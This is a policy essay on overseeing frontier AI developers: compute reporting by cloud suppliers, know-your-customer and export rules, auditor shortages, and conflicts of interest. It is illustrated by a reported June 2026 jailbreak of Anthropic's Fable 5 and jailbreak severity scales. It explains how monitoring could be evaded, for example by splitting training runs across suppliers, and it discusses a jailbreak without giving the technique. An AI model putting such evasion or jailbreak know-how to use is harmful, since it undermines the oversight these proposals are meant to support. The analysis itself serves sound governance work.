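A similar exercise would be easy to run in AI. A regulator could give every developer the same open-weight model, ask each to assess it under its own framework, and publish the results. If one company rated the model "high" for biological weapons and another thought it needed no safeguards, the regulator would know their ratings of their own models weren't comparable. The developers would know they were taking part in an exercise and might be more careful than usual, so the results would probably understate how much their ratings usually differ.

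In 2017 the committee agreed a floor under banks' own calculations, so that a bank's total risk-weighted assets could not fall below 72.5% of the amount given by a standard method. An AI regulator could similarly let developers use their own tests but require at least the safeguards indicated by a common one. Someone would first have to develop a common test that experts trusted, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests this will be difficult.

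### Finding qualified auditors

Few people can do this work. An auditor may need to understand how developers train models, search very large sets of logs, and judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous. Companies that build frontier models want the same people and can usually pay them more. Khan notes that the certified assessors OpenAI's blueprint relies on do not yet exist as a profession and building one would take years.

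The incidents at Irregular suggest how small the field is, since four of the leading developers used the same firm. Sharing an evaluator makes testing more uniform, because one firm can give every model the same test and score the results the same way. But one firm's mistake can also affect most of the industry at once, and a regulator that relied on a single evaluator would have trouble replacing it after a serious failure.

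People also move between the companies and the bodies that study or regulate them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. One of its advisers now works at OpenAI. Such moves are unsurprising in a small field, and a regulator gains from hiring people who know the subject. Strict rules about past and future employers would exclude many of the few qualified people.

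The shortage strengthens Khan's case for government testers, at least for the next few years. A single public team of perhaps fifty good people could examine five developers without waiting for a competitive market in auditors to develop. The team would need the power to choose which developers it examines. METR's pilot covered four developers that had agreed to take part, but a regulator would probably learn more by starting with those that hadn't.

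## What cloud suppliers can see and do

A cloud supplier that rents tens of thousands of chips to a developer has contracts, bills and records of how heavily the chips were used. Heim and colleagues want governments to use those records, with cloud suppliers acting as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks look out for money laundering. Many suppliers have a conflict of interest because they have invested in the developers they would be watching. But even an impartial supplier could carry out only part of the proposal.

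### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

Suppliers would protect models from theft, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. They already guard their buildings, keep customers' systems apart and run firewalls. Heim and colleagues think these measures, together with good precautions by the customer, protect well against most opportunistic attackers but are almost certainly inadequate against hackers working for a state.

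Keeping records takes little new technology. Suppliers already store their customers' identities, orders and hours of use to bill them and maintain the machines. A law would mainly need to set how long suppliers keep the records and when an official may see them. After an incident, the records could help investigators identify which company had been using the machines involved.

Verifying a developer's claims takes more work. Suppose a developer says it is training several small models. The supplier would check whether the machines' activity fits that description, and ask for an explanation if it looked more like one large run. If the law required developers to notify the government before a large run, the supplier could also withhold the chips until it had proof of the notice.

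Enforcement against a whole customer is technically easy. The cloud supplier can close the account, reduce the number of chips or slow the work down while someone investigates. It normally can't single out one of the customer's models without looking at the customer's code or data. To suspend one dangerous model through the supplier, a regulator might therefore have to stop everything the developer runs there, including services that hospitals and banks use. Where the supplier itself sells the model, as Amazon does with Claude, it could presumably stop selling it.

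In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit legal authority in the United States to make a supplier halt a foreign customer's training run because someone might later misuse the model. Existing powers over suppliers covered only foreign customers, so they could not be used against a domestic developer.

### What the records contain

Heim and colleagues interviewed suppliers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what they collect:

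| Information | Does the supplier normally have it? | What it helps to establish | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Often, by giving false details |
| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the customer is training a model or running one | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
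| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some suppliers | How much computing the customer actually did | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and test results | No | What the model is and whether it passed its tests | Suppliers can't normally inspect these |

A large training run is fairly easy to spot because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the outside internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy from data of this kind. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, so the task would be harder in real data centres.

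Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a supplier handles 1,000 large jobs in a year, ten of them frontier training runs, and its software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six reports to the regulator would be false. Heim and colleagues propose first excluding customers without enough chips for a frontier run, then asking the rest to declare what they are doing and investigating the doubtful cases. This seems workable because few customers rent that many chips.

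The software would also need regular updates, because the patterns change as developers change their methods. A developer could also change the patterns on purpose to hide what it is doing.

Supplier records are much better suited to enforcing some rules than others. They could help show that a developer had crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but not that it had tested the model as its safety framework required, or that the model had passed. An agreed pause in training would be the easiest rule for a supplier to help enforce, because it could notice if tens of thousands of chips were still running. The Banks–Schiff bill would let developers agree to such a pause but doesn't provide for anyone to check that they keep to it. Suppliers could do some of that checking for developers that rent their computing power.

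### Adding up the compute

Consider a developer that rents 40,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The total, about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the 10^26 threshold. If the developer splits the work equally between two suppliers, each records about 7 × 10^25 FLOP and has no reason to think its customer has exceeded the threshold. Only a body that combines both suppliers' records can apply it.

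A developer could divide the run by time or by chips. If it divides by time, it uses 40,000 chips at the first supplier for 50 days, then moves the half-trained model to the second. Each supplier sees only half the total computation but the full speed, 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days requires an average of about 1.2 × 10^19 a second, so a rule that also required suppliers to report customers computing at that speed would cover both halves. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring speed as well as totals for this reason.

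If the developer instead uses 20,000 chips at each supplier for the full 100 days, each supplier sees a speed of only 8 × 10^18, and the speed rule fails too. This is harder to do because large training runs have generally needed their chips in one place, and the two halves of a run have to exchange data. Suppliers already measure the traffic entering and leaving their clusters, so they might notice this exchange.

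A regulator could also lower the reporting threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, the developer would need at least 14 suppliers to keep each share of this run below the threshold, but suppliers would also have to report many more honest customers. Using several suppliers can hide a developer's total compute even when the developer isn't trying to avoid reporting. Anthropic, for example, spreads its work over several suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons, and none of them could calculate its total.

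The suppliers would have to count compute in the same way. If one of them had hosted the whole run but assumed that chips average 25% of their top speed, it would have put the total at about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP and reported nothing. Suppliers could settle this by measuring how busy the chips were, but not all of them do. The total of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP is also only an upper limit for any single model, because the customer might have trained ten smaller ones, none near the threshold.

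Suppliers could compare customer records, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other about customers. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique. Two suppliers each enter a list of customers approaching the threshold and learn which names appear on both lists without seeing the rest. They would still have to add up the figures for the customers they share. Having every supplier report to one government office would be simpler, and it would also reduce the antitrust problem because suppliers would not share information with each other.

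### Know-your-customer proposals

None of this works if a developer can use a different name at each supplier. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts banks' identity checks for compute suppliers. The scheme would start at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and the government would revise that threshold regularly. Suppliers bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate when a customer was approaching the threshold.

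Before such a customer crossed the threshold, the supplier would establish:

- the company's legal identity, directors and senior managers;
- its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control it, or who hold at least 25% of it under the American banking definition;
- what it wants the computing for, and whether it is renting on behalf of someone else.

The supplier would then watch for changes, such as signs that a customer that had said it would only run finished models was training one. It would report customers that matched a government list of warning signs, which might include unclear funding, ties to a hostile state or a request for far more compute than today's best models need. If the government banned a customer, the supplier would refuse service.

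Identity checks matter most for little-known companies. Suppliers already know who OpenAI is, and the leading developers would probably pass every ownership test. For these developers, the useful parts of the scheme are the running total and the duty to notice when the work doesn't match the stated purpose. Egan and Heim admit that suppliers would find the stated purpose hard to verify, since training and running a large model both use a great deal of computing.

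Parts of this approach reached American policy. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make suppliers report foreign customers who trained very large models. A rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required American suppliers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues note that critics thought this too broad, bad for privacy and likely to drive customers to foreign competitors.

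President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks could have survived because they also rested on an order he had signed in 2021, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal also covered only foreign customers. American developers would have reported their own training runs, and no supplier would have had to check those reports.

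California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too. Under its final text, whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was training or running on its machines.

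The governor's 2024 veto ended these plans, and SB 53 did not revive them. Even if SB 1047 had become law, its duties for cluster operators would have applied only to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, the same threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for reporting large clusters. That is 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second each. The operator of the 40,000 chips in the example would therefore have had no duties under the bill, even if it hosted the whole run.

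### The November 2026 chip rule

A federal rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 places duties on some suppliers, though for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

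Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

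The supplier's main new duty is to find out who owns its customers. Data centres must perform "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, according to the rule's official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't give an exporter the information, the exporter must presume that the chips are for a prohibited use.

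According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre operator starts renting them to a restricted company. Suppliers that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

This is a real know-your-customer duty, and it reaches suppliers outside the United States because they need American chips. But it does little to enforce safety rules among the leading American developers. A foreign data centre that rents to OpenAI has to establish that no restricted company owns OpenAI or is behind its order. Once it has checked who the customer is, the rule does not require it to report a large training run or ask about safety tests. The rule also exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts, whoever owns them.

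The limit is very low compared with the thresholds in the state laws. At 40% of top speed, 750 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days and take more than ten years to reach 10^26. Because the rule limits capacity, a customer gains nothing by moving to a new supplier halfway through a job. But the rule counts capacity together only within one data centre or across "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as one unit. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of three unconnected suppliers might therefore stay below the limit.

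The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Bureau had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. It now says its rules have prohibited this kind of rental since 2023. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027.

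### What suppliers miss

Google, Meta and xAI train mainly in-house, so the company being regulated keeps the records. Heim and colleagues want more outside scrutiny in such cases, because a supplier that is part of the developer, or its close partner, has an unusually strong incentive to take part in false reporting. They suggest a whistleblower scheme, and perhaps later a licence that a company could lose.

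They also discuss a registry of advanced chips, in which companies would report every sale and transfer. The regulator could then estimate the most computing each company could do, whether it rented or owned its machines. This wouldn't reveal much about the largest companies. A developer with 500,000 chips like those in the example could pass 10^26 FLOP in under six days. The regulator would already know that such a developer could cross the threshold at almost any time, but would still need to know what the chips were doing.

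Electricity use might offer some independent evidence. Heim and colleagues cite studies in which software classified computing jobs quite accurately from power readings alone. But those readings came from individual machines, while a utility's meter covers a whole site running many jobs at once. Some developers are also buying their own generators, as Anthropic has.

If only the United States required checks, customers who disliked them could rent from foreign suppliers. American suppliers also run data centres abroad, where local privacy law may forbid what the US government requires. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers could report to the customer's government, which would share some information with the US government.

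They also describe a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to members with adequate oversight of computing. The November rule similarly restricts access to chips, though its aim is to keep them from Chinese companies. This suggests that such restrictions could work for safety if enough governments wanted them to. Some governments are starting to collect relevant records anyway. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

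Finally, suppliers can help much less when developers run models than when they train them. As Ansari points out, checks on training involve a few large customers with long jobs, whereas a model in use may receive a vast number of small requests, many of them from other software. The supplier can measure how much computing a developer uses to run its models, and from that roughly estimate how many copies are running and how fast. It can't normally tell whether those copies are answering students' questions or doing the developer's own AI research.

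It is also getting harder to distinguish training a model from running one. Part of reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use, because the model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Goemans and colleagues propose governing models through the cloud partly to deal with capability gained after training, but suppliers understand that stage least.

### Privacy objections and possible replies

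A developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and its customers' conversations also pass through the supplier's machines. Suppliers compete partly by promising not to look at either. Foreign customers also worry that a supplier's records may end up with American intelligence agencies. Heim and colleagues cite orders in 2022 that gave the US government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. American suppliers could lose business even under a well-designed reporting rule if customers didn't trust the government to follow it.

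The easiest way for suppliers to reveal less about their customers is to report only totals. Heim and Egan suggest that suppliers tell the government every six months how much computing they have contracted to each region of the world. Suppliers already have these figures, so they could start almost at once. A regional total would show if demand from China suddenly doubled, but not which American developer had broken a rule. For enforcement, suppliers should instead name customers, but only those that are near a threshold or that they have good reason to suspect. This would identify only a handful of large companies.

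Another reply is confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a chip runs code that the chip's owner can't read. The chip can issue a signed statement about what it ran. A developer could use this to prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without showing anyone the model. That would give suppliers the information they lack. Nvidia's H100 and several other common chips have the necessary hardware. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use, and that proofs about training were less developed than proofs about tests.

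Confidential computing can also make enforcement harder. Egan and Heim note that some suppliers design these services so that they themselves can't see customers' data. Unless the law also requires customers to produce the proofs, the technology protects the secrets of dishonest developers as much as those of honest ones.

In September 2026, Ansari published the most recent assessment of how ready such tools are. He rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that 15 rest on technology that a major provider already has in production. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two. The technology underlying the 15 exists, but its reliability against someone trying to defeat it varies a great deal, so the count doesn't mean that 15 tools are ready for a regulator.

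Ansari found that the tools' readiness depends on whether whoever runs the model cooperates. An uncooperative company might misreport which model it was running or tamper with the proof, and none of the 20 tools was adequate against an uncooperative company with a state's resources. Regulators will often need these tools for developers they suspect of breaking the rules, and those developers may well not cooperate.

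Chip-based verification would depend less on trusting the supplier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that the developer hasn't declared. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the developer's secrets but means the test can't distinguish an undeclared training run from other work, such as serving a popular chatbot.

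The auditor would therefore have to compare the results with the developer's own account of what each group of chips was doing, and inspect some of the chips for tampering. In more ambitious designs, the chips would record what they had computed, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's findings suggest that these designs may be years away or impossible. In the meantime, to know as much about Google or Meta as about a developer that rents computing power, a regulator would need the legal right to enter Google's or Meta's data centres and read the machines' logs.

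## When the cloud supplier is also an investor and a competitor

The fourth premise is that a supplier that notices something wrong at a developer would make the same decision about whether to report it, whoever the customer was. That is doubtful, because the largest cloud companies both invest in and compete with the developers that rent from them. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about a weakness in a model made by Anthropic, which Amazon hosts, partly owns and competes with. By the next evening Anthropic had withdrawn the model worldwide.

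### Rent, shares and rival models

A cloud supplier that rents chips to a developer has a reason to keep quiet about its safety violations. If a regulator suspends the developer's models, the developer needs fewer chips and may take its next contract to another supplier. Long contracts weaken this motive. Anthropic has to pay Amazon even for capacity it doesn't use, so a short suspension would cost Amazon little rent, though Amazon would lose some sales of Claude to its own cloud customers.

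Owning part of the developer also gives a cloud supplier a reason to keep quiet about safety flaws, and the sums can be much larger. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's last funding round before the June events valued it at $965 billion. If Amazon still held the roughly 15% stake it had in November, each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $1.4 billion on paper. A part-owner wants a dangerous flaw fixed before it causes a disaster, but it can usually achieve that by telling the developer privately.

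A supplier that sells a rival model has a reason to complain about a developer's model, because if that model is suspended, some of its customers will buy the supplier's own. The supplier might report weaknesses that it would overlook in its own model, or exaggerate them.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all three interests in Anthropic, so the direction in which each leans depends on the amounts. Suppose a report to the regulator would get a model suspended and reduce the developer's value by $1 billion. Two suppliers have the same evidence, but only one of them owns 15% of the developer. In millions of dollars, with invented figures, reporting would bring them:

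| | Supplier with a 15% stake | Supplier with no stake |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rent and fees | −50 | −50 |
| Fall in the value of its stake | −150 | 0 |
| Extra profit from its own model | +80 | +80 |
| Total | −120 | +30 |

The part-owner stays quiet about the same breach that the other supplier reports. A law that fined suppliers for silence could change the part-owner's decision if the expected fine exceeded $120 million. It would not stop the other supplier from reporting trivial or doubtful problems.

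Some evidence suggests that ownership affects how suppliers treat their customers. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the Federal Trade Commission found that large cloud companies gave companies they had invested in priority over smaller startups for scarce chips. A supplier would have a similar motive to favor those companies when deciding whether to report a breach, though reporting a breach is different from allocating chips.

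### From Amazon's finding to a worldwide withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations.

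Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

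Amazon has not confirmed any of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments regularly ask large cloud providers about security risks, according to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*. This implies that officials asked Amazon, whereas Herrera and Nolan write that Jassy raised the subject himself. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* reports that he was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

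On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

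Talks in Washington ended the following Tuesday without agreement. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do, based on a letter from Lutnick:

- look for security risks proactively and deal with them;
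- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Officials have since threatened to use export controls on AI models again.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also stops harmless requests more often.

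### Recklessness or a misunderstanding?

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote in a post that officials had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to insider.gr's *Amazon*, a Greek article based on Reuters reporting.

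Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises Politico's reconstruction of the 24 hours before the order. Amodei had several tense calls with Bessent, Lutnick and other officials, who considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof of a security problem. One official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

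Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

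After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that, in comparisons it ran itself, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts similarly wrote in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good".

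The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Someone close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it considered Fable a security threat. That is consistent with hours of pleading if all of it took place that Friday.

It is also unclear how much the jailbreak mattered. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspicions of such access were part of the reason for the June order. Those suspicions would help explain why the order was about foreigners, and why it covered Mythos 5 when Amazon's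 finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's finding may have prompted a decision that some officials already wanted.

The order's legal basis is uncertain too. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

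### How evenly did the government treat developers?

The order failed the first of the six senses of "uniform", the same written duty, because it was a letter to one company. No published rule specified how well a model's safeguards had to resist jailbreaks. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). When Lutnick lifted the controls, his terms gave Anthropic continuing duties for its future models, and there's no sign that its rivals received the same letter.

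If Anthropic's comparisons are right, coverage was also uneven, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed on the market even though they could do what had worried the government.

Whether the government applied the same substantive standard to every developer depends on what the standard was. If the standard was that no public model may produce the results in Amazon's report, several other models also failed it and only Anthropic faced consequences. But officials may have thought that a model with exceptional hacking abilities needs stronger safeguards than an ordinary one, because even a small gap might give users access to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says this technique gave no access to those abilities, which only independent tests could settle. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though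 the company's paraphrase is weaker evidence than a published CAISI report would be.

The chance of detection probably differed between companies' models too. Amazon had been among the first companies to use Mythos and had a team testing Fable 5. It isn't known whether anyone tested OpenAI's or Google's latest models as hard and then spoke to a cabinet secretary. Jassy said he was worried about every company's models, but he had a specific finding about only one.

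Amazon found the weakness by using a released model, as any skilled customer could have done, and didn't need its records as a cloud supplier. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about whether suppliers would notice a secret training run or a hidden incident.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed its public launch at the government's request. Altman posted that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan. Anthropic, by contrast, had to recall a model that was already public, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. The request to OpenAI is evidence that officials weren't interested only in Anthropic. However, insider.gr relays a report, which Reuters could not confirm, that an official thought other companies were unlikely to face similar controls.

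The burden on Anthropic seems to have been bearable. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* puts its annualized revenue in May at more than $47 billion. At that rate, the company would bring in about $2.4 billion in the eighteen or nineteen days that Fable 5 was offline. It probably lost much less because it kept selling its other models, but the same order could have ruined a company with only one product. Five months later, Anthropic listed at about $2 trillion.

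Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration make it harder to assume the government was impartial. In February, after Anthropic sought limits on the use of its technology in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Trump told federal agencies to stop using it. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge struck down one of the department's designations and found that it had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court upheld another, according to Harris and Cho. Neither ruling was about the June order.

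Amazon, a part-owner with billions of dollars at stake, told the government about a problem, which is some evidence against the fear that investors will always keep quiet. But Jassy may not have expected the government to do anything so drastic, and he may have thought he was risking very little. One report also can't show how often suppliers stay silent, because a supplier that stayed silent would not have made the news.

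### The record of banks

Banks, like cloud suppliers, earn money from the customers they are supposed to watch, and they have reported on those customers for decades. American law requires them to report cash transactions above $10,000 and any transactions they find suspicious. They may not tell a customer about a suspicious-activity report, and the law protects them from lawsuits over it.

In October 2024 TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the reporting law. According to the Justice Department, it had failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by value, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Its executives had insisted on a flat compliance budget while profits and risks grew. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion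 in total to the Justice Department and its regulators, and one regulator capped the size of its American retail business.

TD Bank had a legal duty to report suspicious transactions, backed by large penalties, and still neglected it for years. Much of the failure came from not monitoring payments, which left the bank with no grounds to suspect them. Its regulators and internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. No comparable regulator examines how well cloud suppliers watch AI developers, so similar neglect could last longer.

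TD Bank was an extreme case, but cloud suppliers may have stronger reasons than banks to look away. One launderer brings in a tiny part of a large bank's income, whereas Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon over $100 billion each. A supplier can also own a seventh of the developer it would be reporting, while banks rarely have such a stake in their customers. However, a cloud regulator would have an easier job than a bank regulator, because it could check every supplier's records on each of perhaps ten developers.

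### Mandatory reports

A supplier that must report every serious finding can't use its reports to help a company it owns or hurt a rival. A clear legal duty also makes it easier for a supplier to be honest, since the customer can hardly blame it for obeying the law. The duty would need a defined trigger, a deadline and a single recipient with technical staff, such as CAISI. In June, Amazon's finding reached the Treasury Secretary because Jassy happened to be on a call about something else. If CAISI had tested the finding first, officials would at least have known before they acted whether other models had the same problem.

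TD Bank's record suggests that suppliers required to report problems must also be required to look for them. Otherwise, a supplier can test its competitors' models thoroughly and barely test those from developers it has invested in. A regulator could require any supplier that tests one model's safeguards to run the same tests on every model it sells, including its own, and to keep the results. An inspector could then compare those results with what the supplier reported.

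### One severity scale for every company

In June nobody had an agreed way to say how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's early version has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. It combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
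- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the scoring stops at 0. Otherwise, the scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published version 1.0 of its own framework for grading AI jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework scores four similar components from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

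According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding gave an attacker nothing new and would have scored 0 on the scale. That result favors Anthropic, so its support for the scale isn't surprising. Still, the scale would have reduced much of the argument to whether other available models could do the same thing, which a third party could test in a few days.

Measuring each jailbreak against existing tools can give two developers different scores for the same weakness. Suppose developer A releases the first model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and a jailbreak of it scores 3. Six months later, developer B releases an equally capable model with the same weakness. If A hasn't fixed its model by then, attackers can already use it, so the jailbreak of B's model may score 0. The scores correctly reflect how much each jailbreak adds to the danger, but A faces an emergency and B doesn't, even though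 their conduct was the same. If the whole industry let its safeguards slip, everyone's scores would fall. An outside body could reduce this problem by setting the baseline once a year and excluding rivals' known but unrepaired weaknesses from it.

Someone also has to assign the scores. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many of the leading developers, writes that the developers listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems. He describes this as the experience of an organisation with good contacts, so an unknown researcher presumably does worse. An independent scorer would help, but would not have restrained the government in June unless a law had tied the government's powers to the score.

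### Separating cloud and model businesses

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator recommends structural separation for the cloud industry, a remedy the United States has used on utilities. Separation would remove two of the three conflicts if it barred cloud companies from making AI models or owning shares in developers, but suppliers would still want the rental income from developers. Separation could also help with detection, because Google's model business would have to rent computing power from a separate company with its own records and legal duties.

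Separation would force Google to split up an operation that designs chips, data centres and models together, and developers would lose some of their largest investors. Safety reporting alone probably doesn't justify that, though the competition arguments might. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator also proposes neutrality requirements, which would be easier to introduce. For safety, these could require a supplier's reporting team to answer to its compliance department rather than to the people who manage its investments or sell its models. Each report could also state the supplier's stake in the developer and any products it sells that compete with the developer's, so that the regulator would know when to ask for a second opinion.

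### Protecting good-faith reports

Suppliers may hesitate to report if a customer can sue them for breach of confidence, and outside researchers have even less protection. Gleave notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. A law could give anyone who reports to the designated agency the kind of immunity that banks have.

"Good faith" is hard to judge when the person reporting also sells a rival model. A simpler rule would protect any accurate, complete report sent to the right place, whatever its author stood to gain, and punish people who knowingly send false ones. Amazon would then have had nothing to fear from telling CAISI about Fable 5, and nobody would have needed to work out Jassy's motives.

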